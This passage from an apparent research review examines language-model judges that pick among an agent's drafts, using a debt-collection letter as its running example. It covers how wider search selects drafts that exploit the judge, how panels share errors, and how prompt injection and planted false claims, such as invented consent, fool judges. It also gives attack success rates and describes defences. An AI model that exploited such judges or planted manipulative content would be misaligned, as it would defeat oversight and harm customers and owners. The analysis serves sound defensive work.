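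Quality can also keep improving as the number of candidates grows. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the best of up to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions, using a list of criteria specific to each question. A separate, stronger language model then graded the winners. The average improvement over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 points with 40, and the judge's choice beat a single answer in all 32 combinations they tested.

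This result is the best evidence here that a wide search can be safe with a prompted judge. But the grader, like the judge, was a language model that scored answers by criteria, so it may have shared some of the judge's mistakes. The result is also about average quality, which a rare exploit would hardly affect.

### Why more judges may not help

A natural remedy is to require several different judges to agree. Zhou tried a panel of three models from different families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, that accepted an answer only if all three did. After self-play, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Training the generator against the panel itself raised that to 73%, and a larger judge not used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often than before.

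Zhou's proof explains why a panel like this falls short. It assumes that every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and that the judges are otherwise independent. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, which is half of the wrong answers overall. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But all three accept 73% of the plausible wrong answers and almost none of the rest, which is 36.5% overall. If selection leaves only the plausible wrong answers, the panel accepts 73% of them.

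The same reasoning applies to majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can never change the panel's decision from accept to reject. As an answer becomes more plausible, the chance that such a panel accepts it never falls. If every judge is nearly certain to accept the most plausible wrong answers, the panel is too.

Zhou's own figures suggest that shared mistakes were only part of the problem. Two of the three judges accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers, and the third accepted 57%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers; they actually accepted 55%. Shared mistakes mattered more on the programming problems, where the judges were stricter. All three accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes had been independent.

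Other work has found the same dependence between judges when nobody was trying to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation c are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style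 did not eliminate the shared errors.

Feng and colleagues found that panels were usually a little more consistent than their best member, while debates between copies of one model usually reduced consistency. Greater consistency wouldn't help the workshop if every member of the panel is biased toward a caring tone.

Zhou's proof does not cover a judge that relies on different information, such as one that checks the letter against the accounts. Adding such a judge seems more promising than adding a third opinion on the wording. But access to the facts is not always enough. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. It still failed the agent because of a false note in which a supposed expert reported a problem. The judge's score was 0.99 without the note and 0.70 with it. At the workshop,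 a line saying that a lawyer had approved the threat might instead raise the score, outweighing what the judge had read in the accounts.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a remedy that worked far better than a panel. The judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and could accept only if the two matched. When the judge was just told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on a set of 128 questions. With the new requirement, the same model accepted 1.2% of the same wrong answers, and its own answers were correct 97% of the time.

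Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls the judge's own reasoning toward it. Anchoring can be detected because an independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes exactly the same mistake, so it cannot accept a larger share of wrong answers than it gets wrong itself. This judge solved about 93% of the problems when it couldn't see the answer, which puts the limit at about 7%. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it could see them, about ten times that limit, so the displayed answers evidently influenced its solutions despite the instruction.

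Asking a judge for reasons does not have the same effect as asking it for a commitment. In one set of experiments by Zhang and colleagues, judges wrote a critique either before or after their verdict. Models trained on the verdicts usually did better when the critique came second, although developers would normally expect it to help if it came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match. In both cases the judge could see the answer while writing the critique, so the critique did not have to be independent of the answer.

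Zhou's remedy changed both the order of the steps and the rule for accepting an answer. Under the new rule, the judge only checks whether two final answers match, rather than deciding whether an answer is good enough, and a persuasive explanation can't make two different numbers match. Some of the improvement may come from this stricter rule, which makes the remedy harder to apply to tasks where answers can't simply be matched.

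Programs are such a task, since two correct ones can look quite different. Zhou had the judges sketch their own solution before they assessed the 16 programs, with these results:

| Qwen judge | Gap with 16 programs, ordinary judging | Gap with 16 programs, own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| 4 billion | not reported | 0.308 |
| 8 billion | 0.378 | 0.227 |
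| 14 billion | not reported | 0.225 |

The smallest judge got worse because most of its own solutions were wrong, which gave it a bad standard for comparing the programs. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved but still overrated the winners. Its gap fell to zero with one program per problem but was 0.227 with 16, so a developer who tested it on single programs would have found no bias. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it means that developers should test an ethics judge with the number of drafts that the agent will use.

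### Committing to a view of the right action

An ethics judge could also read the customer's history and the workshop's accounts, then write down what it would do before reading the four draft letters. None of these studies tried this. Zhou's method needs an answer that can be matched exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

In the strictest version, the agent would send a letter only if it takes the action the judge had named. In the difficult situation described earlier, the generator writes a threat 20% of the time, and an agent with 16 drafts sends one 97% of the time. If the judge is a fresh copy of the same model, it would also propose a threat 20% of the time. An agent that sends whichever draft matches the judge's proposal would then send a threat about 19% of the time. Adding more drafts cannot raise this above 20%, because the judge has already chosen the action.

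With this protection, however, the judge's proposal determines the action, and the search adds almost nothing except a choice of wording. The agent would have had the same 20% chance of making a threat if it had sent its first draft. In maths this doesn't matter, because there is one right answer and the draft only needs to be checked against it. But the workshop has at least two good options, and a judge that had proposed the reminder would reject the instalment offer, which may be better.

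A looser version would let the judge decide how closely each letter matches its own proposal. That would admit the instalment offer, but a well-phrased letter could again influence the judgement. If the judge had written "send a polite reminder that shows consideration", it might well conclude that C fits.

The judge would probably do better to commit to a set of requirements than to a single action. Before it sees any letter, it could write that the letter must not contradict the accounts, must not threaten a step the owner doesn't plan to take, and must give the customer a realistic way to pay. The reminder and the instalment offer could both pass, while C would fail the first two requirements. Each requirement also poses a narrower question than how ethical the letter is, and the first can be checked against the firm's records.

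The closest evidence for this comes from Feng and colleagues. They suspected that judges contradict themselves partly because they apply different standards to different pairs of answers, so they had the judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair. Self-contradiction fell by 16.1% and inconsistencies in the overall ranking by 11.0%. This is a modest improvement compared with Zhou's, and it is only in consistency. Zhang and colleagues' judges, which picked better winners as the number of candidates rose to 40, also used fixed criteria, but those came with the questions. A judge's own list could be worse. In *Time to REFLECT*, general criteria helped all four judges assess finished reports but sometimes made them worse at assessing records of an agent's work.

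A wide search can still exploit fixed requirements, because it will favour letters that meet them all, even in ways nobody intended. If no requirement covers contacting the customer's clients, a letter that does so politely could pass. But fixing the requirements in advance does prevent a draft from changing them. To check how much this matters, a designer could have the judge write its requirements twice, once before it sees the drafts and once after. If "shows concern for the firm's staff" appears only on the second list, the threat has influenced the standard the judge will use to assess it.

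The commitment, whatever its form, can be no better than the judge's own view of what is right. Zhou's smallest judge became less reliable when it had to rely on its own solutions. An ethics judge could also become less reliable if its unaided view is poor or changes with the wording of the question.

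## How accurately and steadily models judge the ethics of actions

In text games with labelled actions, agents that choose by an ethics score commit far fewer violations than agents that play only for points. But the games offer a fixed list of actions, so these results don't show what would happen if agents searched more widely. In other experiments, language models often change a moral verdict when only the wording of the case or the format of the question changes. How much this matters for an agent depends largely on whether the change affects the verdicts on all its candidate actions alike.

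### Choosing actions by ethics score in text games

MACHIAVELLI is a set of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player reads a passage and picks an action from a list. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Labels record how much power an action gives the player, whether it makes other characters worse off, and whether it involves any of 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, stealing or killing. Interactive tests like this are rare. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, found only two that used interactive scenarios, one of them the MACHIAVELLI paper.

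Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, started with agents trained only to score points, which committed more violations than a player choosing at random. They then trained a small language model to detect each kind of violation, using scenes from other games. At each scene, this classifier gives every listed action a probability, which is highest for the action that looks least likely to involve the violation. The agent chooses action a with probability

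π(a) = (1 − α) × P_points(a) + α × P_ethics(a)

Here P_points comes from the original agent and P_ethics from the classifier. The weight α runs from 0, which uses only the original agent, to 1, which uses only the classifier. If the original agent would snap the man's neck with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives that action 0.05, then with α at 0.5 the combined agent still does it 47.5% of the time. Even a perfect classifier could not get this below 45%, because half the weight stays on the original agent's probability of 0.9. The method resembles soft best-of-n because the formula gives probabilities instead of always taking the top action.

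The trial used ten games, and each steered agent avoided one kind of violation. The table gives the number of violations of that kind, scaled so that the random player's count is 100. The oracle agent chooses by the true labels.

| Violation to avoid | Points only | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162.2 | 101.0 | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| Deception | 141.8 | 78.9 | 64.6 | 33.8 |
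| Manipulation | 167.2 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 30.0 |
| Unfairness | 171.7 | 99.9 | 89.9 | 22.6 |

The improvement lowered the agent's score from 29.7% of the available points to 15.6% at α = 0.5 and 11.9% at α = 1.0, about what the random player earned. Avoiding one violation also did little to reduce the others. At α = 1.0, total violations averaged 94.7, only slightly below random play, partly because the alternative to a killing in these games is often a milder wrong, such as a lie.

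### What 88.8% accuracy is worth

The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average. Because most actions involve no violation, a classifier can be accurate overall even if most of the actions it flags are not violations. The classifier for killing was 92.5% accurate and caught 94.2% of killings. But its F1 score, which combines the share of killings it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was only 0.203. These figures imply that about 11% of the actions it flagged involved killing.

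A more informative measure is the share of the oracle's improvement over random play that the classifiers achieved, which is similar to the recovery measure used earlier for judges of chatbot answers. This share was about 71% for killing, 54% for deception, 34% for manipulation and 13% for unfairness. The classifiers for killing, deception and manipulation were all between 90% and 92.5% accurate, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how much they helped. These shares are rough, because results varied a lot between games and some of the shortfall may come from choosing actions by probability instead of taking the top one.

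The trial doesn't test a wider search, because the game's author wrote the list of actions and the agent can't add to it. In a wider search, the killings the classifier misses would matter more than its false alarms. If one draft in ten involved killing and the classifier missed 5.8% of those, a set of nine drafts would contain at least one missed killing about 5% of the time, and a set of 64 about 31% of the time. The classifier wouldn't steer the agent away from that draft, though the agent might still choose another.

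The judge was also a classifier trained on labelled scenes from similar games, while an ethics judge has only its prompt. Mujtaba and colleagues did test one agent closer to the ethics-judge design. They told Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to be altruistic and honest, and asked which action on the list fitted best. Killing fell to 77, but deception rose to 108, slightly worse than random play. Current models would very likely do much better.

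Even the models of 2025 did well on written cases. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), people compared language models' moral reasoning with human answers on 12 short cases, and no model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five aspects tested. But Snoswell and colleagues point out that nearly all such tests give the model the morally relevant facts already picked out. Only one of the 69 papers they surveyed made a model find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. The workshop's judge has to do both, since nobody tells it that the accounts contradict the letter about the wages.

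### The same conflict told differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each one in 11 ways while keeping the central conflict. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other person, both or neither.

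When the models judged the same text again, their verdicts changed about 8% of the time, ranging from 4% for GPT-4.1 to 13% for DeepSeek. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, so they had no clear effect beyond this noise. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. These retellings also removed the forum's slang, and the judge's instructions changed to match, so the point of view may account for only part of the effect.

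Small additions to the narrator's account changed 10.8% of verdicts, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In one story, a narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea that makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the narrator ended by asking for a verdict. When the narrator instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming the narrator. Across all the stories, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

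Changing how the researchers asked for the verdict had a larger effect. On unaltered stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model on repeated questions, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts. When the researchers gave the story with no instructions and had another model classify the reply, 55% of verdicts differed. Some of that difference is probably classification error, since two people sorting the same replies agreed only 66% of the time. Models designed to reason at length were not much steadier, changing 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

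The verdicts were least stable where reasonable people might disagree. Rewriting changed 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 9% of verdicts that the other person was at fault. This is fairly reassuring for the workshop, because a threat should get a fairly stable rating if the judge recognizes it as one, but it doesn't help if the judge fails to detect that the threat is false.

### Endorsements and irrelevant stories

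Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models respond when an answer is endorsed without a reason. The models answered two-option factual and moral questions, then answered them again with a note saying that experts, or most people, had chosen a particular option. With the strongest wording, notes favouring the wrong option made models abandon a correct moral answer 37.1% of the time, and notes favouring the right option made them correct a wrong one 36.8% of the time. On factual questions, the helpful notes changed answers more often than the misleading ones, at 40.2% against 31.8%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

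That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, sorting them into "correct" and "wrong" is effectively random, and notes against them should change both groups equally often. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%, so the problem may be how the questions were converted to two options.

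An unsupported endorsement often changes a moral verdict, and this finding doesn't depend on those labels. The share of correct answers that changed ranged from about 10% for Llama-3.1-70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. Brief reasoning raised the average from 37.1% to 50.7%, often because the model used the endorsement as a premise.

Telling the models not to follow outside opinion without evidence reduced the rate to 16.3%. It also made them less likely to accept helpful corrections, but this would matter little for an ethics judge, because the judge rarely has reason to believe a draft letter's claims about its own merits.

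Text unrelated to the case can also affect verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral choices. One unpleasant story describes a drunk man grabbing the reader's sleeve at a train station. The table gives the average probability of the moral option in cases where one option is clearly better.

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
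|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

About 20 of the 30 points Llama lost came from adding any story at all, so the emotional content explains only the remaining nine or so. GPT-4.1 was far steadier, but its probability of choosing the clearly worse option still rose from about 0.2% to 1.2%, which could matter for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger for two of the smaller models. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it.

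### Which errors change the choice

Scoring errors can change which draft wins only if they differ between drafts.

Some of the instability in these studies may affect all candidates alike. In another test by Shaw and colleagues, unpleasant stories raised Qwen's average probability of calling an everyday action wrong from 12% to 33%. An upsetting email from the customer might likewise make the workshop's judge harsher on every letter.

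An error shared by all the scores can still do harm if the judge has a veto. Taking 1.5 points off every letter has the same effect as raising the threshold from 7 to 8.5, and only the threat passes at 8.5.

Text that every draft shares can still bias a judge toward some drafts over others. In Shaw and colleagues' two-option test, putting the same story before both options changed which one the model preferred. Changing the judge's instructions can also shift its preferences. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* had models choose among four ways out of a dilemma, two of which avoided the original either-or choice. GPT-4o chose one of those two 40.7% of the time when asked only which option was ethical, and 59.0% when asked which would resolve the conflict. For GPT-5, the rates were 68.8% and 67.8%.

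The judge's instructions stay the same however many drafts the agent writes, so a wider search can't exploit differences between instructions. The instructions still help determine which drafts the judge overrates. A designer should therefore test the judge with the exact prompt and format the agent will use, because results from another format may not apply.

A wider search helps the agent most when the judge's errors depend on what each draft contains, because each new letter might have a tone, a point of view or an endorsement that the judge overrates. A phrase's average effect can be misleading, since the search selects the highest-scoring letter. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, self-defence made the narrator look worse on average. But if the same phrase lowers the scores of nine letters and raises the score of a tenth, the agent may well send the tenth.

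Judges can also have biases about the actions themselves. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better. Each person had done two things, which the models had also rated separately. All ten models preferred a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to a person with two minor virtues, even when the separate ratings added up to nearly the same total. This preference averaged 35 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons.

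An ethics judge with this bias might overrate a letter that combines a dramatic act of generosity with a small lie. The preference is not clearly a mistake, since 25 people disagreed about five such comparisons. But if the designers consider it a mistake, a panel of different models probably won't correct it, because the models all favoured the same side in those comparisons.

A designer could measure a judge's sensitivity to wording by comparing its scores for several descriptions of the same action. If the scores vary widely, it may help to have another model summarize plainly what each draft does, in a fixed format, before the judge sees it. This would remove much of the variation in tone, but it would also add a new source of error, because a summary that left out the false claim about the wages would make the threat look better.

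### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested the ethics-judge design by varying the number of drafts and getting independent ethical ratings of the winners. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this test.

| Study | Number of candidates | What selects | Candidates | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Fixed by the game | Trained ethics classifiers | Game actions | Annotators' labels |
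| Wachi and colleagues (described below) | 1 to 256 | Safety filter, then reward model | Chatbot responses | Another classifier |
| Khattar and colleagues | 1 to 75 | Faulty simulation | Robot movements | Accurate simulation |
| Zhou | 1 to 16 | Prompted language model | Computer programs | Hidden tests |

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) come closest to the ethical question in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They tested a design like the workshop agent that vetoes letters below a threshold and then picks the one most likely to bring in the money. A small Qwen model wrote 256 responses to each of 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful content. A safety filter removed the responses it flagged as unsafe, and a reward model picked the best of the rest. A separate classifier then checked whether the chosen response was unsafe.

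With one reward model, unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with a single candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another, they fell to 6.8%. The responses, filter and safety labels were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the responses. With 256 candidates, the filter left no safe response to pick in only 1.6% of choices. In another 11.7% with the first reward model and 5.3% with the second, an unsafe response outscored the safe ones.

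Wachi and colleagues also proved that the chance of an unsafe choice can approach 100% as n grows, however rarely the filter makes a mistake. This happens if, as n grows, there is always some high score that at least one unsafe response almost certainly reaches but the safe responses almost never do.

In an illustrative simulation, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and also pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. Safe candidates score 0.8 on average and unsafe ones 0.2, but the unsafe scores vary five times as much. The chance of choosing an unsafe candidate rises from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. The same assumptions give about 10% with 64 candidates.

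So a judge can rate dishonest letters lower on average and still pick one from a large set, if its ratings of dishonest letters vary more. This greater variation is plausible because a dishonest writer can make up whatever suits the letter, while an honest one has to keep to the facts. The result with the second reward model shows that this pattern doesn't always occur, at least with up to 256 candidates. A designer could check for it by comparing the spread of the judge's scores for honest and dishonest drafts.

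The full experiment need not be very expensive. Wachi and colleagues generated their responses once and used the same pool for every number of candidates. An ethics-judge experiment could do this too, and people would need to rate only the drafts that the judge scores highest at some number of candidates. If the judge scores 256 drafts separately and the researchers consider them one at a time in random order, about six drafts on average will hold the top score at some point. For 500 decisions, people would need to make about 3,000 ethical ratings to cover every number of candidates from 1 to 256, compared with 128,000 to rate every draft.

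## Manipulative content in the agent's environment

An agent that collects debts reads emails from people who owe money, some of whom have a reason to mislead it. Suppose the workshop's customer replies that the owner agreed by phone to cancel the invoice, when no such call took place. The agent may then send a letter writing off the $4,800 owed to the owner, and the ethics judge may rate that letter highly because it seems to keep a promise. Candidate C exploited the judge by accident, but here an outsider deliberately chooses what the judge gets wrong and who gains from it.

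### How outside text reaches the judge

Manipulative content reaches the judge most directly through the description of the situation. The judge needs an account of what has happened so far, so the software gives it the emails or a summary of them, and the customer's claim appears next to the owner's instructions.

The claim can also reach the judge through the generator, which reads the email and may repeat the claim in a letter or its attached justification. If the justification reads "the owner has approved the write-off", the judge can't tell that the only source is the person who owes the money. Withholding the email from the judge would not prevent this.

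A judge that gathers its own evidence may come across the claim on its own. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that retrieve documents, inspect files and consult other judges before giving a verdict. Such a judge might search the inbox for proof of the phone call and find the customer's email.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much a justification alone can change a verdict. The researchers rewrote the agents' stated reasoning in 800 records of tasks on websites, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Models then judged whether each agent had succeeded. False claims of progress raised the share of failures that GPT-4o and one other judge accepted as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points, while a more confident tone raised it by 5 to 10 points. The judges were assessing success rather than ethics, but they accepted claims even when the screenshots contradicted them, and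 the workshop's records contain no evidence against the claim of a phone call.

### Instructions and false facts

Planted text can contain instructions to the agent, which is prompt injection, or just false information. For an ethics judge, the most dangerous false information is about morally important facts, such as an invented victim (a sick child whose treatment depends on the money) or invented consent (the phone call). A judge that applied the designers' standard perfectly would still overrate the write-off if it treated either story as true.

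In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that defences designed to find hidden commands can't detect false information, because true and false claims usually look alike. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models misleading documents in 60 invented scenarios and asked whether to include each one in a summary for a user. The models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of them. They included fake charity appeals, the category closest to an invented victim, 99.5% of the time on average. Including a document is a much smaller step than giving away money, but like a judge, the model had to assess a text.

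Consent is difficult to judge for similar reasons. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that correctly say they can't verify a person's claimed identity but later treat it as established. Even a verified identity would not establish consent. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) distinguishes knowing who sent a message from having evidence for its claims and permission for the action it requests. The workshop's email is from the customer, but there is no evidence of the call, and customers can't authorize canceling their own debts.

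Many false claims will have little effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added an unsupported remark about the other person's habits to push verdicts in the narrator's favour, 10.6% of verdicts changed, compared with 8.1% when they added an irrelevant detail such as the weather. But those remarks only made the other person look worse, whereas a false claim of consent could settle the case if the judge believed it.

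### When more drafts help the customer

The effect of a wider search depends on how many drafts act on the planted text and whether that text fools the judge. Suppose the generator writes off the debt in 10% of its drafts after reading the email, and that the judge always ranks such a draft first if it is fooled and last if it isn't. The table gives the chance that the agent writes off the debt. The last column assumes that 20% of such emails fool the judge, and that an email that fools it affects its scores for all the drafts.

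| Drafts (n) | Judge always fooled | Judge never fooled | Judge fooled by 20% of emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 7% |
| 9 | 61% | almost 0% | 12% |
| 16 | 81% | almost 0% | 16% |
| 64 | 99.9% | almost 0% | 20% |

The second column again uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the judge is never fooled, a wider search protects the agent, because there is almost always an honest draft to choose. As the number of drafts grows, the last column approaches the share of emails that fool the judge, so the agent becomes about as easy to fool as its judge, however resistant the generator is. With nine drafts, this judge would have to resist about 84% of such emails to match an agent that sends its first draft.

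If the same model generates and judges the drafts, the same emails may fool it in both roles. Suppose the 20% of emails that fool the judge also lead the generator to write off the debt in half its drafts, while the other emails have no effect. With one draft, the chance of a write-off is still 10%, but with four drafts it is now 19%.

If every draft writes off the debt, a wider search makes no difference, because the judge can only choose the wording. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) gives a formula for a similar case, in which someone plants items in a pool of training data and developers keep the highest-scoring ones. If a share r of the pool is planted, the planted share of the selected items is larger by a factor of

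E = S_p / (r × S_p + (1 − r) × S_c)

Here S_p is the fraction of planted items that score high enough to be kept, and S_c is the same fraction for clean items. When every item is planted, r and E are both 1. In one experiment, cutting the planted share from 10% to 0.5% raised E from 7.0 to 12.8. Selection favoured planted items more strongly when they were rarer, but their share of the kept items fell from 70% to about 6%.

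The planted text can benefit the customer, whether or not it is the same in every draft, if it raises some drafts' scores more than others. For example, if all the drafts mention the phone call but only one cancels the debt, the judge may score that one higher because it is consistent with the supposed agreement.

A planted claim always favours the action its author wants, unlike ordinary noise in the judge's scores, and the author can try again. If each email containing such a claim had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten emails worked would be about 40%.

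Asking the judge several times is a weak defence because a judge fooled once by an answer tends to be fooled again, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes. In *Gaming the Judge*, increasing the majority vote from four judgements to 32 reduced the effect of false progress claims on two judges by only 8 to 12 points.

### What injection benchmarks measure

Most published success rates for prompt injection are for attacks on the model that acts, which is closer to the generator than to a separate judge. These rates help estimate the 10% in the example but not the 20%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and concludes that language models used as judges have significant security weaknesses.

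*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) planted instructions in the files and program output that agents encountered during 40 command-line tasks. Across 19 models, the planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to a model that graded the run records, and in 15.4% according to automatic checks. The grader's success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across the tested models, though the lowest comes from runs that a spending limit ended early. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with planted text. A user who checked only whether the agent had completed the task might therefore notice nothing wrong.

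The software around the model also affects these rates. When the researchers reran previously successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, only 22.4% succeeded again.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang et al., 2026) tested six types of attack on 87 longer tasks. Depending on the type, attacks succeeded 1.2% to 59.1% of the time against GPT-5 and 3.5% to 63.2% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average for GPT-5 was 39%, but the highest rate may be a better guide to the risk, because an attacker who can try several types will keep the one that works.

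Some newer systems do much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks actions before the agent carries them out. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode on. With it off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, so the judge had little to prevent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review, which suggests that a separate judge can stop about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

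Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, not against these judges. The attacks also aimed at plainly harmful results, such as fraud and data theft, and the judges only had to block them. The danger is less obvious when an ethics judge is choosing between a write-off and a reminder.

### Limiting what the judge reads

One defence is to give the judge a structured account of each action and its expected effects. *AgentTrust* (2026) records an action's type, tool, exact content and parameters. For the write-off, a record might show that the email cancels $4,800 and that the owner has approved no discount. Mou and colleagues found that planted text succeeded much less often when tools returned their results in a structured format instead of free text.

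If the generator writes the expected effects in the record, it can copy the customer's claim into them. A separate summarizing model could make the same mistake or leave out something important. Software can fill in the amount and the approval status from the firm's own records, but it can't easily determine how a letter will affect a worried customer. The ethics judge also has to read the letter, including its persuasive language, because the wording is part of the action. A coding agent's judge, by contrast, can assess a command without reading any argument for it.

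A simpler defense is to withhold the generator's justification from the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the action judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own text so that the agent couldn't talk the judge into a bad decision, and they removed tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. Putting both back made the judge worse at catching actions that exceeded what the user had authorized.

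This judge can't always tell whether the agent found a detail, such as a job number, in a search result or made it up. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the agent's reasoning lowered judges' recognition rate for real successes by up to 13 percentage points.

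Google's Chrome browser uses a similar design. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a critic that receives only metadata about a proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job. Judging ethics is often harder. If the customer really has a sick child, a judge that can't read the email may rate a stern reminder as decent.

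More context can help if it comes from a reliable source. In tests with Apollo Research, a safety organization, Anthropic reduced the action judge's miss rate from 12% to 7%, mainly by telling it more about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. So the source of the context seems to matter more than the amount. The workshop could give its judge the accounts, the payment history and the owner's instructions, but withhold the customer's own words.

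*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a compromise for agents that operate a computer. An isolated model reads the untrusted content and answers specific questions in a fixed format. At the workshop, it might report only whether the customer claims hardship and what payment date the customer offers. Instructions and emotional language would be much less likely to reach the judge. A false claim of hardship would still reach the judge as a "yes", and the judge could miss ethically relevant details.

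### Marking untrusted text

Designers can also let the judge read outside text but label it as untrusted. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with acting agents on a harder set of cases, where 58.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Labelling everything the agent read reduced the rate to 25.7%, and explicit instructions to ignore planted commands reduced it to 14.3%. The labels also lowered one model's task completion by 18.3 points. The instructions improved completion for some models and lowered it for others.

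A label identifies where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. A more sceptical judge may also reject honest claims. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave models 196 false notices, some requesting payments, each paired with a legitimate one. With a simple warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 7% of the false notices, down from 29%, but it also carried out fewer legitimate requests correctly, 48% instead of 89%. In *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), a judge that had to reconsider whether each action might be an attack became more suspicious of everything, so its success on legitimate tasks fell to 71.43%.

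Kanaan and colleagues also found that five models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy. The ethics-judge design has an advantage here because the software acts on the judge's score, which the generator can't overrule. But this helps only if the score takes into account whether the information behind a letter is trustworthy. A judge prompted to rate only how ethical a letter is may give a high score to a kind letter based on a story it would rate untrustworthy.

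### Checking the claims

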